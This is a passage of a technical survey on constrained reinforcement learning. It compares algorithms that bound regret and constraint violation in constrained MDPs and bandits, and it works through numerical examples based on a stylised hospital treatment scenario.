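In reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit problem, an action also affects the state in which the learner acts next. The standard model with a cost limit is the episodic constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP). Each of T episodes has H steps. At every step the learner sees the current state, picks an action, receives a reward and incurs a cost, both between 0 and 1, and then moves to a random new state. The probabilities of the new states depend on the current state and action, and are unknown to the learner. A policy specifies an action, or a probability distribution over actions, for every step and state. Its expected total cost over an episode must be at most τ. Regret and violation are summed over episodes instead of rounds.

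Suppose a hospital treats each patient for five days. On any day the patient is either stable or critical, and the doctors give a mild or a strong treatment. The strong treatment brings more progress, which is the reward, but makes the patient more likely to be critical the next day. The constraint is an average of at most 2 critical days per stay. If every patient gets the mild treatment every day, a fifth are critical on any given day, which averages 1 critical day per stay. This mild policy therefore has a margin of δ = 2 − 1 = 1.

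### Errors that carry over to later steps

Suppose the strong treatment on day 1 makes a patient critical on day 2 with probability 0.3, but the learner estimates 0.25. In a bandit, the cost estimate would be off by 0.05. Here a patient who becomes critical on day 2 may stay critical until day 5, so the estimated cost of the stay can be off by 0.05·4 = 0.2. Estimation errors on later days add to this.

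A learner that wants to stay within the limit has to allow for this. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, add

(1 + HS)·√(Z/N)

to the estimated cost of an action. (Their first author is Tao Liu; Xin Liu led the work on the pessimistic-optimistic bandit algorithm.) S is the number of states, N is how often the learner has taken the action in this state and step, and Z is a logarithmic factor. The 1 covers the error in the cost itself. HS covers the transitions, because each of S probabilities may be wrong and each mistake can affect a later cost of up to H. In the hospital HS is 10, so the unknown transitions account for ten elevenths of the allowance.

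Before 2021, *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* gave algorithms with regret and cumulative violation of order H²√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, where A is the number of actions. Zheng and Ratliff gave an algorithm that stayed within the constraint limit with regret of order T^(3/4), but it required the transition probabilities to be known. Liu and his coauthors gave two algorithms for unknown transitions, which differ in the initial knowledge they require.

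### Starting from a known safe policy

The first algorithm, OptPess-LP, requires a strictly feasible policy π⁰ and its expected cost c⁰. In the hospital, π⁰ is the mild treatment and c⁰ is 1. Before each episode, the learner computes the cost of π⁰ with the allowance included, and then does one of two things:

- If this pessimistic cost is at least (τ + c⁰)/2, halfway between the safe cost and the limit, the learner plays π⁰ again.
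- Otherwise it considers all policies whose pessimistic cost is at most τ and plays the one with the highest optimistic reward. It finds this policy with a linear program that has on the order of SAH variables.

This tightens the constraint, because requiring a pessimistic cost of at most τ is the same as requiring an estimated cost of at most τ minus an allowance. The allowance is larger for policies that lead through unfamiliar states, and it shrinks as the learner visits those states.

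With probability at least 1 − p, where the user picks p, every policy the learner plays has an expected cost within the limit. There is no start-up period with violations, and no episode has to offset another. The guarantee concerns expected cost, so a single patient may still be critical on all five days. For margins up to 1, regret is of order

(H³/δ)·√(S³AT) + H⁵S³A/δ²,

up to logarithmic factors.

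The second term comes from the start-up period, in which the learner plays only π⁰. The allowance shrinks as 1/√N and has to fall below δ/2, so the number of episodes needed grows as 1/δ². This number is at most on the order of H⁴S³A/δ², and each episode can lose up to H in reward.

In the hospital, with a horizon of a million patients and p = 0.01, the start-up period lasts about 540,000 patients even if all the estimates are exactly right. With a limit of 1.5 critical days instead of 2, the margin would be 0.5 and the period would last four times as long, which is longer than the whole run.

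The factor 1/δ in the first term comes from the reward estimates. If the best policy looks unsafe under pessimistic costs, the learner cannot play it, but it can play a mixture of that policy and π⁰. By the mixing argument, the smaller the margin, the more of π⁰ this mixture needs. OptPess-LP adds a bonus containing the factor 4H/δ to the reward estimates, so that the mixture's estimated reward is at least as high as the best policy's true reward. In the hospital, the bonus is 231·√(Z/N), which is 21 times the allowance for cost. It exceeds the largest possible daily reward until the doctors have given a treatment about 1.3 million times to patients in the same condition on the same day of their stay. Over a run of a million patients, the learner would therefore hardly begin to favour the better treatment, though it would stay within the limit.

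### Smaller allowances

Later work kept the guarantee for every episode and reduced the allowance. DOPE (Bura et al., 2022) uses confidence intervals that are narrower for unlikely transitions. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee et al., 2024) reduced the allowance further with DOPE+. Like OptPess-LP, both algorithms need a known safe policy.

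| Algorithm | Regret, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| OptPess-LP (2021) | H³√(S³AT)/δ |
| DOPE (2022) | H³√(S²AT)/δ |
| DOPE+ (2024) | H^2.5·√(S²AT)/δ |
| Lower bound for any algorithm | H^1.5·√(SAT) |

DOPE+ improves on earlier algorithms by bounding variance more tightly. The cost of the remaining steps can vary by up to H depending on the next state, and the earlier algorithms allow for this much variation at every step, which adds up to a variance of order H³ over the H steps of an episode. But a whole episode costs at most H, so the variances from the individual steps add up to at most H². The typical standard deviation per step is therefore about √H instead of H.

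If the margin grows in proportion to H, the regret of DOPE+ is of order H^1.5·√(S²AT), which exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √S. The lower bound comes from unconstrained reinforcement learning, so it does not depend on δ.

The new allowance is no smaller for short episodes. Its main term has the factor 8√H, compared with 2H in DOPE, so the factor is smaller in DOPE+ only if an episode has more than 16 steps. DOPE+ also adds a term containing 10,000·H²S², although this term shrinks faster as visits accumulate. Yu and colleagues also repaired a step in the proof for DOPE that assumes the allowance never increases from one episode to the next, although it can under the original definition.

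### Knowing only a safe cost level

The second algorithm of Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual, doesn't need to be given a safe policy. The learner knows only that some policy has an expected cost of c⁰, which gives the margin. If it estimated costs pessimistically, every policy would look unsafe at first and it would have nothing to fall back on. It therefore estimates costs optimistically and adds a shrinking tightening εₜ to its virtual queue, as the bandit algorithm for unknown costs does. The queue length divided by δH√t sets the weight on cost in the learner's objective. For a given weight, choosing the policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem without a constraint. The learner can solve it by working backwards from the last step, which is much faster than solving a linear program.

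The tightening is

εₜ = 5H²√(S³A)·(log(t/p′) + 1)/√(t·log(t/p′)),

where p′ is p/(16S²AH). This odd form has a simple sum. Over T episodes it adds up to about

10H²√(S³A)·√(T·log(T/p′)).

As in the bandit proof, total violation is at most the sum of the errors in the cost estimates and the final queue length, minus the total tightening. Of the 10 units of tightening, 8 offset the errors. The remaining 2 must offset the queue length, whose bound grows as 8H²√T, again without a factor of 1/δ.

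This leaves the start-up period. With probability at least 1 − p, the violation is at most of order

C·(H − τ) + H²√(S³A·C),

where C is the first episode from which εₜ stays at or below δ/2. Since C does not depend on T, the violation is bounded. The tightening shrinks roughly as 1/√t, so C grows as 1/δ², up to logarithmic factors, as the start-up period of OptPess-LP does. But OptPess-LP gives up reward during this period, while OptPess-PrimalDual may exceed the limit.

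The constant is very large. In the hospital, ε starts at about 1,800, although no stay can include more than 5 critical days, and falls to half the margin only after about 30 million patients. The proof bounds the violation until then by the worst case of 3 critical days above the limit for every patient, or 90 million in total. The true violation is probably far smaller. For the first 1.7 million patients, ε exceeds the limit of 2, so the queue grows whatever the learner does, and the learner mainly tries to avoid critical days.

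Liu and colleagues state their theorem as a constant bound on violation, but their proof also shows that the unused part of the tightening eventually cancels the violation from the start-up period too, as in the bandit algorithm. If we ignore the smaller logarithmic terms, this takes about 15 billion patients in the example, and that number again grows roughly as 1/δ⁴.

The regret is of the same order as for OptPess-LP. By the mixing argument, a tightening of εₜ lowers the benchmark's reward by at most εₜH/δ per episode, and the sum of these losses accounts for the term (H³/δ)·√(S³AT). Both methods have a regret bound larger than that of the 2020 algorithms by a factor of H/δ, which is 5 in the hospital example, but they reduce the violation from order √T to zero or a constant.

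### Learning without a model

The algorithms so far are model-based, meaning they estimate the probability of every transition. For H steps, S states and A actions, this takes a table with HS²A entries. A model-free algorithm stores only estimates of the future reward and, in the constrained setting, the future cost for each step, state and action. Each of these takes a table with HSA entries. With 10 steps, 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 100,000 entries per table, compared with 100 million for the transitions.

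Wei, Liu and Ying (2021), in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, introduced a method of this kind called Triple-Q. The name refers to the two tables, which the field calls Q-functions, and the virtual queue. The learner picks the action with the best combination of estimated future reward and priced future cost, and corrects the table entries after each step. (The paper states the constraint as a minimum to reach instead of a limit on cost, and shows that the two are equivalent.)

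The price cannot change after every episode. The right entries depend on how the learner acts later, which depends on the price, so a constantly moving price would leave the tables permanently out of date. Triple-Q therefore keeps the queue fixed for T^0.6 episodes at a time, which the paper calls a frame. With a million episodes, a frame has about 4,000 of them and the price changes about 250 times. The tightening is

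ε = 8√(SAH⁶ι³)/T^0.2, with ι = 128·log(√(2SAH)·T).

Regret is of order (H⁴/δ)·√(SA)·T^0.8, up to logarithmic factors. Over a million episodes, T^0.8 is about 63,000 and √T is 1,000. The rate is worse because two requirements conflict:

- **Learning the tables.** Entries for early steps build on entries for later steps that are still changing, so the learner has to discount old observations and averages over fewer of them. In a frame of L episodes the errors add up to about L^(2/3), and over all T/L frames to T/L^(1/3). Long frames keep this sum small.
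- **Adjusting the price.** The queue changes only once per frame. With the best scaling of the price, the loss from slow adjustment is of order √(TL), so short frames are better.

The two are equal at L = T^0.6, where both are T^0.8. Offsetting violations of this order requires a tightening ε of order T^(−0.2), up to logarithmic factors, which reduces the reward by a further T^0.8.

For a long enough run, cumulative violation is at most zero at the end, both in expectation and with high probability. The learner doesn't need to know δ, but the theorem requires

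T ≥ (16√(SAH⁶ι³)/δ)⁵,

which ensures that ε is at most half the margin. The hospital has only two states and two treatments, yet this comes to about 2·10⁴⁹ patients. Halving the margin multiplies the number by more than 32.

Zhou, Wei and Ying (2023), in *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs*, reduced the rate to √T for some problems. They used an older result that in a constrained MDP with N constraints, some optimal policy makes a random choice in at most N combinations of step and state. The hospital has one constraint and ten such combinations, so the best policy can follow a fixed rule in nine of them. A learner that knows which combination needs a random choice mainly has to learn the right probability.

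The paper's algorithm, PRI, first runs Triple-Q many times for T^0.25 episodes each, to find actions it can remove without lowering the reward. It then uses T episodes to learn how often to use each of the remaining fixed policies, and another T episodes to turn the mixture into a single policy. The tightening is log²(T)/√T. PRI has no violation and regret of order H√T, up to logarithmic factors, and this leading term does not depend on the numbers of states and actions. The paper also gives an example in which every algorithm has either regret or violation of order H√T.

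The result covers only "well-separated" problems, because Triple-Q has to learn from short trial runs whether an action matters. With a million episodes, each run has T^0.25 ≈ 32 patients, and it is hard to see how Triple-Q could learn much from so few. Even with 10¹² episodes, each run has only 1,000.

### Counting samples instead of regret

Violations during training in a simulator harm nobody, so the question is how many simulated steps a learner needs to find a good policy that satisfies the constraint. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) applies tightening to this question. The process it studies runs forever, without episodes, and a reward or cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. The learner can use the simulator to sample the outcome of any action in any state.

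To get within α of the best reward, their algorithm, called CSPDA, needs on the order of

SA·log(SA)/((1 − γ)²δ²α²)

samples for one constraint. A regret of T^0.8, as for Triple-Q, corresponds to 1/α⁵ samples. For α = 0.1, the two factors are 100 and 100,000. The comparison favours CSPDA, though, because Triple-Q has no simulator and has to reach each state through its own actions.

CSPDA tightens the constraint by an amount of order √(SA·log(SA)/T)/(1 − γ), where T is the number of samples. Without tightening, the same number of samples gives a policy that may violate the constraint by up to α. Tightening removes this violation, though only in expectation over training runs, and triples the bound on lost reward. Because errors shrink as 1/√T, restoring the original bound takes nine times as many samples.

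A table cannot hold every state of a robot or a power grid. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Natural Policy* (Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal, 2022) therefore studies policies with adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Its algorithm, C-NPG-PDA, repeatedly adjusts the parameters to increase the reward minus a weighted constraint cost. It needs on the order of 1/α⁴ samples, compared with 1/α⁶ for an earlier method.

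With a limited set of parameters, the learner may be unable to represent the best policy or to estimate the right direction exactly. The tightening must also cover this error, so it includes the term δ·√b, where b measures the error. Unlike the other terms, this one does not shrink with more training, so the learner keeps losing some reward unless it uses a richer set of policies. The violation is zero on average over the policies in the training run, but some of them may exceed the limit.

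### When the limit itself is unknown

All these algorithms take the limit τ as an input. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) treats it as unknown, and gives as one example a self-driving car in a country with different traffic laws. The learner receives a noisy value of the threshold for each state and action it tries, and estimates the threshold by averaging recent values. The constraint sets a minimum, so the pessimistic version of the paper's algorithm, SPOT, adds a margin of error to the estimated threshold, and the optimistic version subtracts one.

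The pessimistic version of SPOT tightens the constraint by an amount that depends on how well the learner knows the threshold. Its bounds on regret and violation are both of order √T, so it guarantees neither zero nor bounded violation. The tightening covers only errors in the estimated threshold. SPOT still estimates the constraint values optimistically, and nothing offsets the errors in those estimates or the slow adjustment of the dual variable. To reach bounded violation, it would need a further tightening like the one in OptPess-PrimalDual.

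Zuo and He conclude that pessimistic thresholds reduce violation but increase regret. This is plausible, though their theorems do not establish it, because they give upper bounds of the same order for both versions. The analysis of the pessimistic version also assumes that some policy strictly satisfies the pessimistic threshold. This assumption is hard to meet early in training because the margin of error starts at H, the most that any policy can achieve in an episode.

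### Tests on small problems and one with neural networks

The experiments on these methods are mainly tabular. Wei and colleagues tested Triple-Q on a grid in which an agent has to reach a destination and may hit obstacles at most six times per episode on average. Over five trials, Triple-Q learned a good policy that met this limit in about 20,000 episodes. Their theorem requires far more episodes than that before its guarantee applies, so it cannot explain this result.

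The two papers by Bai and his coauthors compare the same algorithm with and without tightening. CSPDA controlled a queue of up to five customers under two constraints, with 200 runs of 100,000 steps each. With tightening, the average values of both constraints ended within their limits, and the reward was similar to that without tightening. The paper's formula, with a hand-set constant, gives a tightening of only about 0.0075, compared with an assumed margin of 0.2. Such a small tightening therefore had little effect on the reward here, but averages over 200 runs do not show how many individual runs broke a constraint.

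C-NPG-PDA ran for 7,000 iterations on one randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. The policy used 35 features for the 50 state-action pairs rather than a neural network. A tightening of 0.5 eliminated the violation that otherwise remained at the end, and the reward converged slightly faster. But no policy can exceed the required minimum by more than 1.45 in this problem, so the tightening used at least a third of the margin, much more than in the queue experiment.

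Wei and colleagues also built Deep Triple-Q, a version that uses neural networks. In their test, an agent steers across a flat map towards a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in a hazardous area. Its expected cost per episode may be at most 15, and the start, goal and hazards change at random between episodes. They report that Deep Triple-Q quickly learned a safe policy with a high reward. Their theorem does not apply to this version, because the proof relies on counting how often the learner has tried each action in each state, and in a continuous space the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state.

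## When the margin is not known (from 2022)

Many of the algorithms described so far take the Slater margin δ as an input. It enters them in four places:

- The size of the tightening. Violation bounds usually contain 1/δ, so the learner needs δ to work out how large ε must be. Yu and Neely's algorithm for fixed constraints needs δ only for this.
- The weight between reward and cost. The pessimistic-optimistic bandit algorithm divides its queue by Vₜ, which is proportional to δ, and OptPess-PrimalDual divides its queue by δH√t.
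- The cap on the dual variable. Zhou and Ji cap it at 4B/δ, and Slivkins and his coauthors set their total penalty weight in the same way.
- The length of the safe start-up phase. OptPess-LP plays its safe policy until the pessimistic cost of that policy falls below the halfway point between its true cost and the limit.

A learner can know δ, the largest margin that any policy achieves, without knowing a policy that achieves it. Suppose a hospital's limit is two critical days per stay, and it reads that another hospital with similar patients averages one. It then knows that the margin is at least 1, but not which treatments achieve it. That is enough for OptPess-PrimalDual, but OptPess-LP also needs the policy. A hospital that has a safe policy can measure that policy's margin by using it. The measured value is only a lower bound on δ, because another policy may have a larger margin.

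### Guessing too high or too low

Suppose the bandit algorithm of Liu and colleagues runs with one constraint and a guess d in place of δ. The guess enters only through Vₜ, which becomes d·√(2t/3). The proof bounds the queue by 4Vₜ/δ plus smaller terms, and this δ is the true margin, because it comes from the actual costs of the strictly feasible policy. Two quantities then decide the violation:

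bound on the queue: 3.27·(d/δ)·√t

total tightening: 4.90·√t

The violation bound eventually reaches zero only if the tightening grows faster, which requires d < 1.5δ. A guess that is too low keeps the guarantee and even shortens the start-up period, but it raises the regret bound. The part of that bound due to drift is 4.90√t/d, so it doubles when the guess halves. The part due to tightening depends on the true margin and stays the same. For a true margin of 0.4:

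| Guess d | Violation bound reaches zero after | Drift part of the regret bound after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27,000 rounds | 49,000 |
| 0.2 | 43,000 rounds | 24,500 |
| 0.4 | 170,000 rounds | 12,200 |
| 0.5 | 690,000 rounds | 9,800 |
| 0.6 or more | never | 8,200 or less |

These numbers are bounds, and an actual run can do much better. In the two-action example with known rewards, the learner with the correct guess of 0.4 earned about 5,546 over 10,000 rounds. With a guess of 0.1 it would earn about 5,522, and with a guess of 1, far above the threshold of 0.6, it would earn about 5,595 and still end up 405 below the limit. The queue settles near Vₜ times the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which is 1 here, while the proof allows for 4/δ = 10.

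Guessing too high a margin leads to overspending when the correct price is high. Suppose the safe action earns nothing and costs 0.05 less than the limit, while the risky action earns 1 and costs 0.05 more. The margin δ is 0.05 and the correct price is 10. With a guess of 1, the queue settles near 8.16√t. The tightening covers only 4.90√t, so the learner overspends by 3.27√t, or about 3,270 after a million rounds. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the correct price is never above 1/δ, so in the long run the learner can overspend only if the guess exceeds 6δ.

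A wrong guess of the margin does more harm when it sets a cap on the dual variable. With B = 1 and a guess of 0.5, Zhou and Ji's cap is 8, below the correct value of 10. When the dual variable is 8, the risky action is worth 0.6 and the safe one 0.4, so the learner plays the risky action in every round and exceeds the budget by 50,000 over a million rounds.

In OptPess-LP, overstating the margin lowers the reward but does not make the learner unsafe, because the pessimistic cost estimates keep every policy within the limit whatever the guess. Suppose the doctors believe the mild treatment causes no critical days, when it causes one per stay. The halfway point then falls from 1.5 days to 1. The pessimistic cost of the mild treatment stays above its true cost of 1, so it never falls below the halfway point and the learner never tries anything else.

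### Measuring the margin of a known safe action

Liu and colleagues mention that a learner with a known safe action can estimate δ by playing it for a while. If costs lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean, gives the number of rounds needed for an accuracy of α:

n = log(2/p)/(2α²),

where p is the probability that the estimate is off by more than α. In the two-action example, the safe action has a margin of 0.4. Measuring it to within 0.2 with a failure probability of 1 percent takes 67 rounds. For a margin of 0.04, the same relative accuracy takes about 6,600 rounds. The safe action stays within the limit on average, so the measurement costs only reward. Afterwards the learner should use the low end of the plausible range, because the violation guarantee tolerates low guesses better than high ones.

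The learner would need a rough idea of δ to choose α in advance. The paper on OptPess-LP by Liu and colleagues avoids this with a stopping rule in its Appendix E. The learner runs the safe policy and estimates its margin, with a possible error of wₖ after k episodes. It stops once the estimate is at least 3wₖ, and then uses the estimate minus wₖ as the margin. With high probability, this value is between half the true margin and the true margin. OptPess-LP can take it as input and still satisfy the constraint in every episode, with regret of the same order.

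The appendix sets wₖ = √(log(2T/p)/(kH)), so the measurement takes at most 1 + 16·log(2T/p)/(Hδ²) episodes, where δ is the margin of the safe policy. In the five-day hospital example, with a million patients, δ = 1 and p = 0.01, that is 62 patients. But this wₖ is too small. It would suit the average cost per step if all steps were independent, while the constraint limits the total over H steps, and a patient who is critical today is more likely to be critical tomorrow. For a total between 0 and H, Hoeffding's inequality gives

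wₖ = H·√(log(2T/p)/(2k)),

and the maximum becomes 1 + 8H²·log(2T/p)/δ², or about 3,800 patients. Even this is small next to the 540,000 patients of the start-up phase, so not knowing the margin of a known safe policy adds little to the cost of learning.

### Playing first and recovering later

Measuring the margin at the start works only if later costs follow the same distribution. *A Unifying Framework for Online Optimization with Long-Term Constraints* (Castiglioni, Celli and colleagues, 2022) gives one algorithm that works for both random and adversarial constraints, without the user having to specify which kind applies. If an adversary chooses the constraints, δ is the margin that a single policy keeps in every round.

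The algorithm takes a lower bound d on δ and computes a working margin d̃, which is d/2 or T^(−1/4), whichever is larger. It then runs in up to two phases:

1. In the play phase, a primal-dual learner balances reward against cost, with prices that sum to at most 1/d̃. This phase ends early if the violation exceeds d̃ times the number of remaining rounds, plus an allowance of order √T/d̃.
2. In the recovery phase, the learner ignores rewards and only reduces the violation, which falls by about δ per round.

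Suppose T = 10,000 and d = 0.4, so d̃ = 0.2. Halfway through, the learner can still reduce its violation by at least 1,000 over the remaining 5,000 rounds, so it switches to recovery at that point only if its violation exceeds 1,000 plus the allowance.

When the constraints are random, the regret bound still holds even though the learner may collect no reward during recovery. With Lagrange multipliers as high as 1/d̃, a low-regret learner builds up enough violation to trigger recovery only if it has also collected much more reward than the benchmark. Castiglioni and colleagues show that this surplus is at least 1 per remaining round, up to learning errors, which makes up for the reward lost in recovery. If the rewards are random too, then with high probability the learner never enters recovery.

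For random constraints and a valid lower bound d of at least 2T^(−1/4), regret and violation are both of order √T/d. If the margin is unknown, the learner sets d = 0 and uses T^(−1/4) instead, and both are of order T^(3/4). A wrong lower bound can be worse than none, because if d is above 2δ, the recovery phase removes less violation per round than the algorithm is designed for, and the remaining violation can grow in proportion to T.

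When the constraints are adversarial, the impossibility result of Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu applies, so the algorithm guarantees only a fraction δ/(1 + δ) of the benchmark's reward, again up to a term of order √T/d. For δ = 0.4, this fraction is 29 percent.

If the constraints are random, the learner can also estimate the margin without knowing a safe action. It spends the first √T rounds looking for a policy with low costs, while a second algorithm puts the weight on the constraint that this policy violates most. The learner then uses the average margin achieved, minus an allowance for errors, as d. After √T rounds the error is of order T^(−1/4), so the estimate is useful only for margins well above that.

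This guarantee requires long runs because its constants are large. With one constraint, a failure probability of 1 percent and a million rounds, the estimate is guaranteed to be at least δ/2 only if the margin exceeds 1.65, which is impossible because no margin can exceed 1. A margin of 0.4 requires about 480 million rounds, even if the two algorithms make no errors of their own. In shorter runs the estimate is still a valid lower bound on the margin, but the learner may get only the T^(3/4) bounds.

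Castiglioni and colleagues point out that no such estimate can work against an adversary, who can leave a wide margin in the early rounds and a narrow one later.

### Low regret on every interval

Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli (2024), in *No-Regret is not enough! Bandits with General Constraints through Adaptive Regret Minimization*, removed the margin as an input for both kinds of constraints. They start with an example in which the usual combination of two low-regret algorithms, one for the actions and one for the price, fails badly. With 9,000 rounds and a margin of 0.5, it looks like this:

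| | Rounds 1–3,000 | Rounds 3,001–6,000 | Rounds 6,001–9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious action | reward 0, g = −0.5 | reward 0, g = −0.5 | reward 0, g = −0.5 |
| Action A | reward 1, g = 0 | reward 0, g = 0 | reward 0, g = +0.5 |
| Action B | reward 0, g = 0 | reward 1, g = 0 | reward 0, g = +0.5 |

Suppose the learner plays A in the first 3,000 rounds and B in all later ones. The price is zero for 6,000 rounds and then jumps to its cap of 1/δ = 2. The learner's total reward minus priced cost is 6,000 − 3,000·2·0.5 = 3,000. Playing the cautious action throughout would also have given 3,000, and playing only A or only B would have given zero, so the learner has no regret. The price algorithm has none either, since it charges the maximum while costs are positive and its price makes no difference before that. Yet the violation is 1,500, a sixth of T, and it stays a sixth of T over any horizon.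 (The paper's description of the example sets g to 1 for A and B in the last third. Its proof uses δ instead, which is necessary, because with g = 1 the learner would have a regret of 3,000.)

The high reward from the first 6,000 rounds offsets the bad choices in the last 3,000. Over the last 3,000 rounds alone, the learner gets −3,000, while the cautious action would have brought +3,000. Bernasconi and colleagues therefore require the algorithm to be "weakly adaptive", meaning that it has low regret on every interval of consecutive rounds. For bandits with finitely many actions, an existing algorithm called EXP3-SIX meets this requirement.

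This property also makes a cap on the price unnecessary. The price follows the usual update with a step size η of order 1/√T that does not contain δ. With m constraints, the sum of the prices nevertheless stays below 13m/δ in every round, with high probability. For one constraint, the proof supposes that the price climbs from 2/δ to 12/δ and derives a contradiction:

1. Each round changes the price by at most η, so the climb takes at least about 10/(δη) rounds.
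2. During the climb the price is at least 2/δ, so the strictly feasible policy would get at least 2 per round in reward minus priced cost.
3. The learner's reward is at most 1 per round. Because the price is rising, its priced costs add up to a positive amount, at least 1/(2δ²η).
4. The learner's regret on this interval is therefore at least 1 per round plus 1/(2δ²η), up to chance variation. For a small enough η, this is more than its guarantee allows.

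The regret bound grows with the square of the Lagrange multiplier, and so as 1/δ². The multiplier-weighted costs in step 3 also grow as 1/δ², so δ cancels when the proof compares the two, and the learner can choose η without knowing the margin.

Dividing the bound on the Lagrange multiplier by the step size gives a violation of order √T/δ, for both random and adversarial constraints. With random constraints, regret is of order √T/δ². Against an adversary, the learner earns at least δ/(1 + δ) of the best unconstrained reward, minus a term of order √T/δ². The proof uses a step size of at most 1/(800m) divided by the learning error, which makes the constants very large. For one constraint, a margin of 0.4 and a failure probability of 1 percent, the violation bound exceeds the number of rounds T until T reaches about 350 billion.

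### From sublinear to zero violation

Low regret on every interval thus gives sublinear violation, not zero violation. Methods that assume no margin achieve only a similar rate. Examples are the 2026 method of Yu and colleagues and, for constrained MDPs, the method in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025).

Tightening could remove the remaining violation when constraints are random, but the required ε depends on the unknown margin. A learner can avoid this problem by tightening slightly more than it would need to offset √T violation alone. Suppose its violation is at most C√T/δ for a known constant C, and it sets ε = C·log(T)/√T. As long as ε is at most δ/2, the learner violates the stricter limit by at most 2C√T/δ. The total tightening over T rounds is C√T·log(T), which cancels this violation once log(T) reaches 2/δ. That happens after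 about 150 rounds for δ = 0.4, but takes more than 10¹⁷ rounds for δ = 0.05.

A learner that knows nothing about δ cannot tell whether its run is long enough. Triple-Q has the same limitation.

In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) study a setting where an adversary chooses the losses, but costs are random and the transition probabilities are fixed. Their algorithm, CV-OPS, takes neither the margin nor a safe policy as input. It first searches for a strictly feasible policy, much like the estimation phase of Castiglioni and colleagues, and stops when the errors of its two algorithms are small enough compared with the margin found. The length of this search does not depend on T. Afterwards, the learner uses the policy it found to stay within the limit in every episode.

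Violations occur only during the search, so the positive-part violation is bounded by a nonzero constant that grows as 1/δ⁴. Stradi and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, even in simple bandit problems, a learner without further knowledge cannot both achieve sublinear regret and satisfy the constraint in every round.

Zero violation is possible even if δ is unknown, provided a safe policy is known. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) starts from a policy with a known margin d, which may be much smaller than δ. Its algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a larger margin and keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode of the search.

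The search randomly mixes a safe policy with a new one. Suppose the hospital's limit is 2 critical days, the mild treatment averages 1, and a new treatment policy might cause as many as 4. The hospital gives each patient the mild treatment with probability 2/3 and tries the new policy with probability 1/3. The expected number of critical days is then at most (2/3)·1 + (1/3)·4 = 2. The guarantee averages over this random choice, so for a patient who receives the new policy, the expected number of critical days may be above the limit.

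After each trial of a new policy, MA-OPS updates two estimates. The optimistic estimate is the largest margin any policy could have, given the data so far, and the pessimistic estimate is the smallest margin the policy with this optimistic value could have. The search ends when d or the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic estimate. With high probability, the learner then has a policy with a margin of at least δ/2, which it can use for the rest of the run.

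The search takes on the order of 1/(dδ) episodes, ignoring logarithms and a factor of H⁴S²A, which is 5,000 in the hospital example. It needs at most on the order of 1/δ² trials, because the estimation errors shrink as one over the square root of the number of trials and must fall below δ. Between trials, the learner must play the safe policy for about overshoot/d episodes to offset the possible overshoot. The possible overshoots add up to order 1/δ over the whole search, which gives 1/(dδ).

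Total regret is of order √T/δ + 1/(dδ), compared with √T/d for a learner that relies on the original safe policy throughout. With d = 0.01 and δ = 0.4, the search makes the √T term 40 times smaller but adds a term of order 250 that does not grow with T.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that satisfies the constraints in every episode can improve on this dependence on T, d and δ by more than logarithmic factors. To prove this for the search term, they compare two problems that look alike at first but in which different actions have the wide margin. A policy that is safe in both problems can play these actions with probability at most about d/δ. Each play gives information of order δ² about which problem the learner faces, so an episode gives only about dδ. Telling the problems apart therefore takes on the order of 1/(dδ) episodes.

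## When the margin is small or absent (from 2022)

A learner can know its margin exactly and still fail because the margin is too small. Suppose the average cost may be at most 0.5 per round, and the learner has three actions:

| Action | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 0.49 |
| Good | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Tempting | 1 | 0.9 |

The best policy always plays the good action, which earns 0.8 per round and uses up the whole limit. Only the safe action stays below the limit, by 0.01, so δ = 0.01.

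Suppose the base learner's total constraint violation can reach 2√T, so the usual rule sets ε = 2/√T. For T below 40,000, ε is more than 0.01 and no policy meets the stricter limit. At T = 40,000, the only policy that meets it plays the safe action every round and earns nothing. At T = 160,000, ε is 0.005, and the best policy under the stricter limit plays the safe action half the time and earns 64,000, compared with 128,000 under the original limit.

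| Rounds | Tightening | Reward lost to tightening | Overspending without tightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.02 | no policy qualifies | 200 (4% of the budget) |
| 40,000 | 0.01 | 32,000 (100%) | 400 (2%) |
| 160,000 | 0.005 | 64,000 (50%) | 800 (1%) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 160,000 (20%) | 2,000 (0.4%) |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0002 | 1,600,000 (2%) | 20,000 (0.04%) |

The tightening loses 80 units of reward for each unit of overspending it prevents. This number comes from the Lagrange multiplier λ. For a given λ, the safe action has value 0.01λ, the good one 0.8 and the tempting one 1 − 0.4λ. The good action is therefore the best for any λ between 0.5 and 80, and without tightening λ only has to reach 0.5. With any tightening, however slight, the learner has to mix the good action with the safe one, and these have equal value only at λ = 80.

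### What the price does when no policy qualifies

With T = 10,000 and ε = 0.02, even the safe action exceeds the stricter limit by 0.01. The dual variable therefore rises in every round, whatever the learner does, and Slater's condition no longer bounds it.

The damage depends on the step size η. Suppose the learner knows all rewards and costs, and η is 1/√T = 0.01. It plays the tempting action for 120 rounds, until the price passes 0.5, then switches to the good action. The price then rises by only 0.0002 per round and ends at about 2.5. The learner never plays the safe action. It finishes 48 over the true limit, compared with about 50 without tightening.

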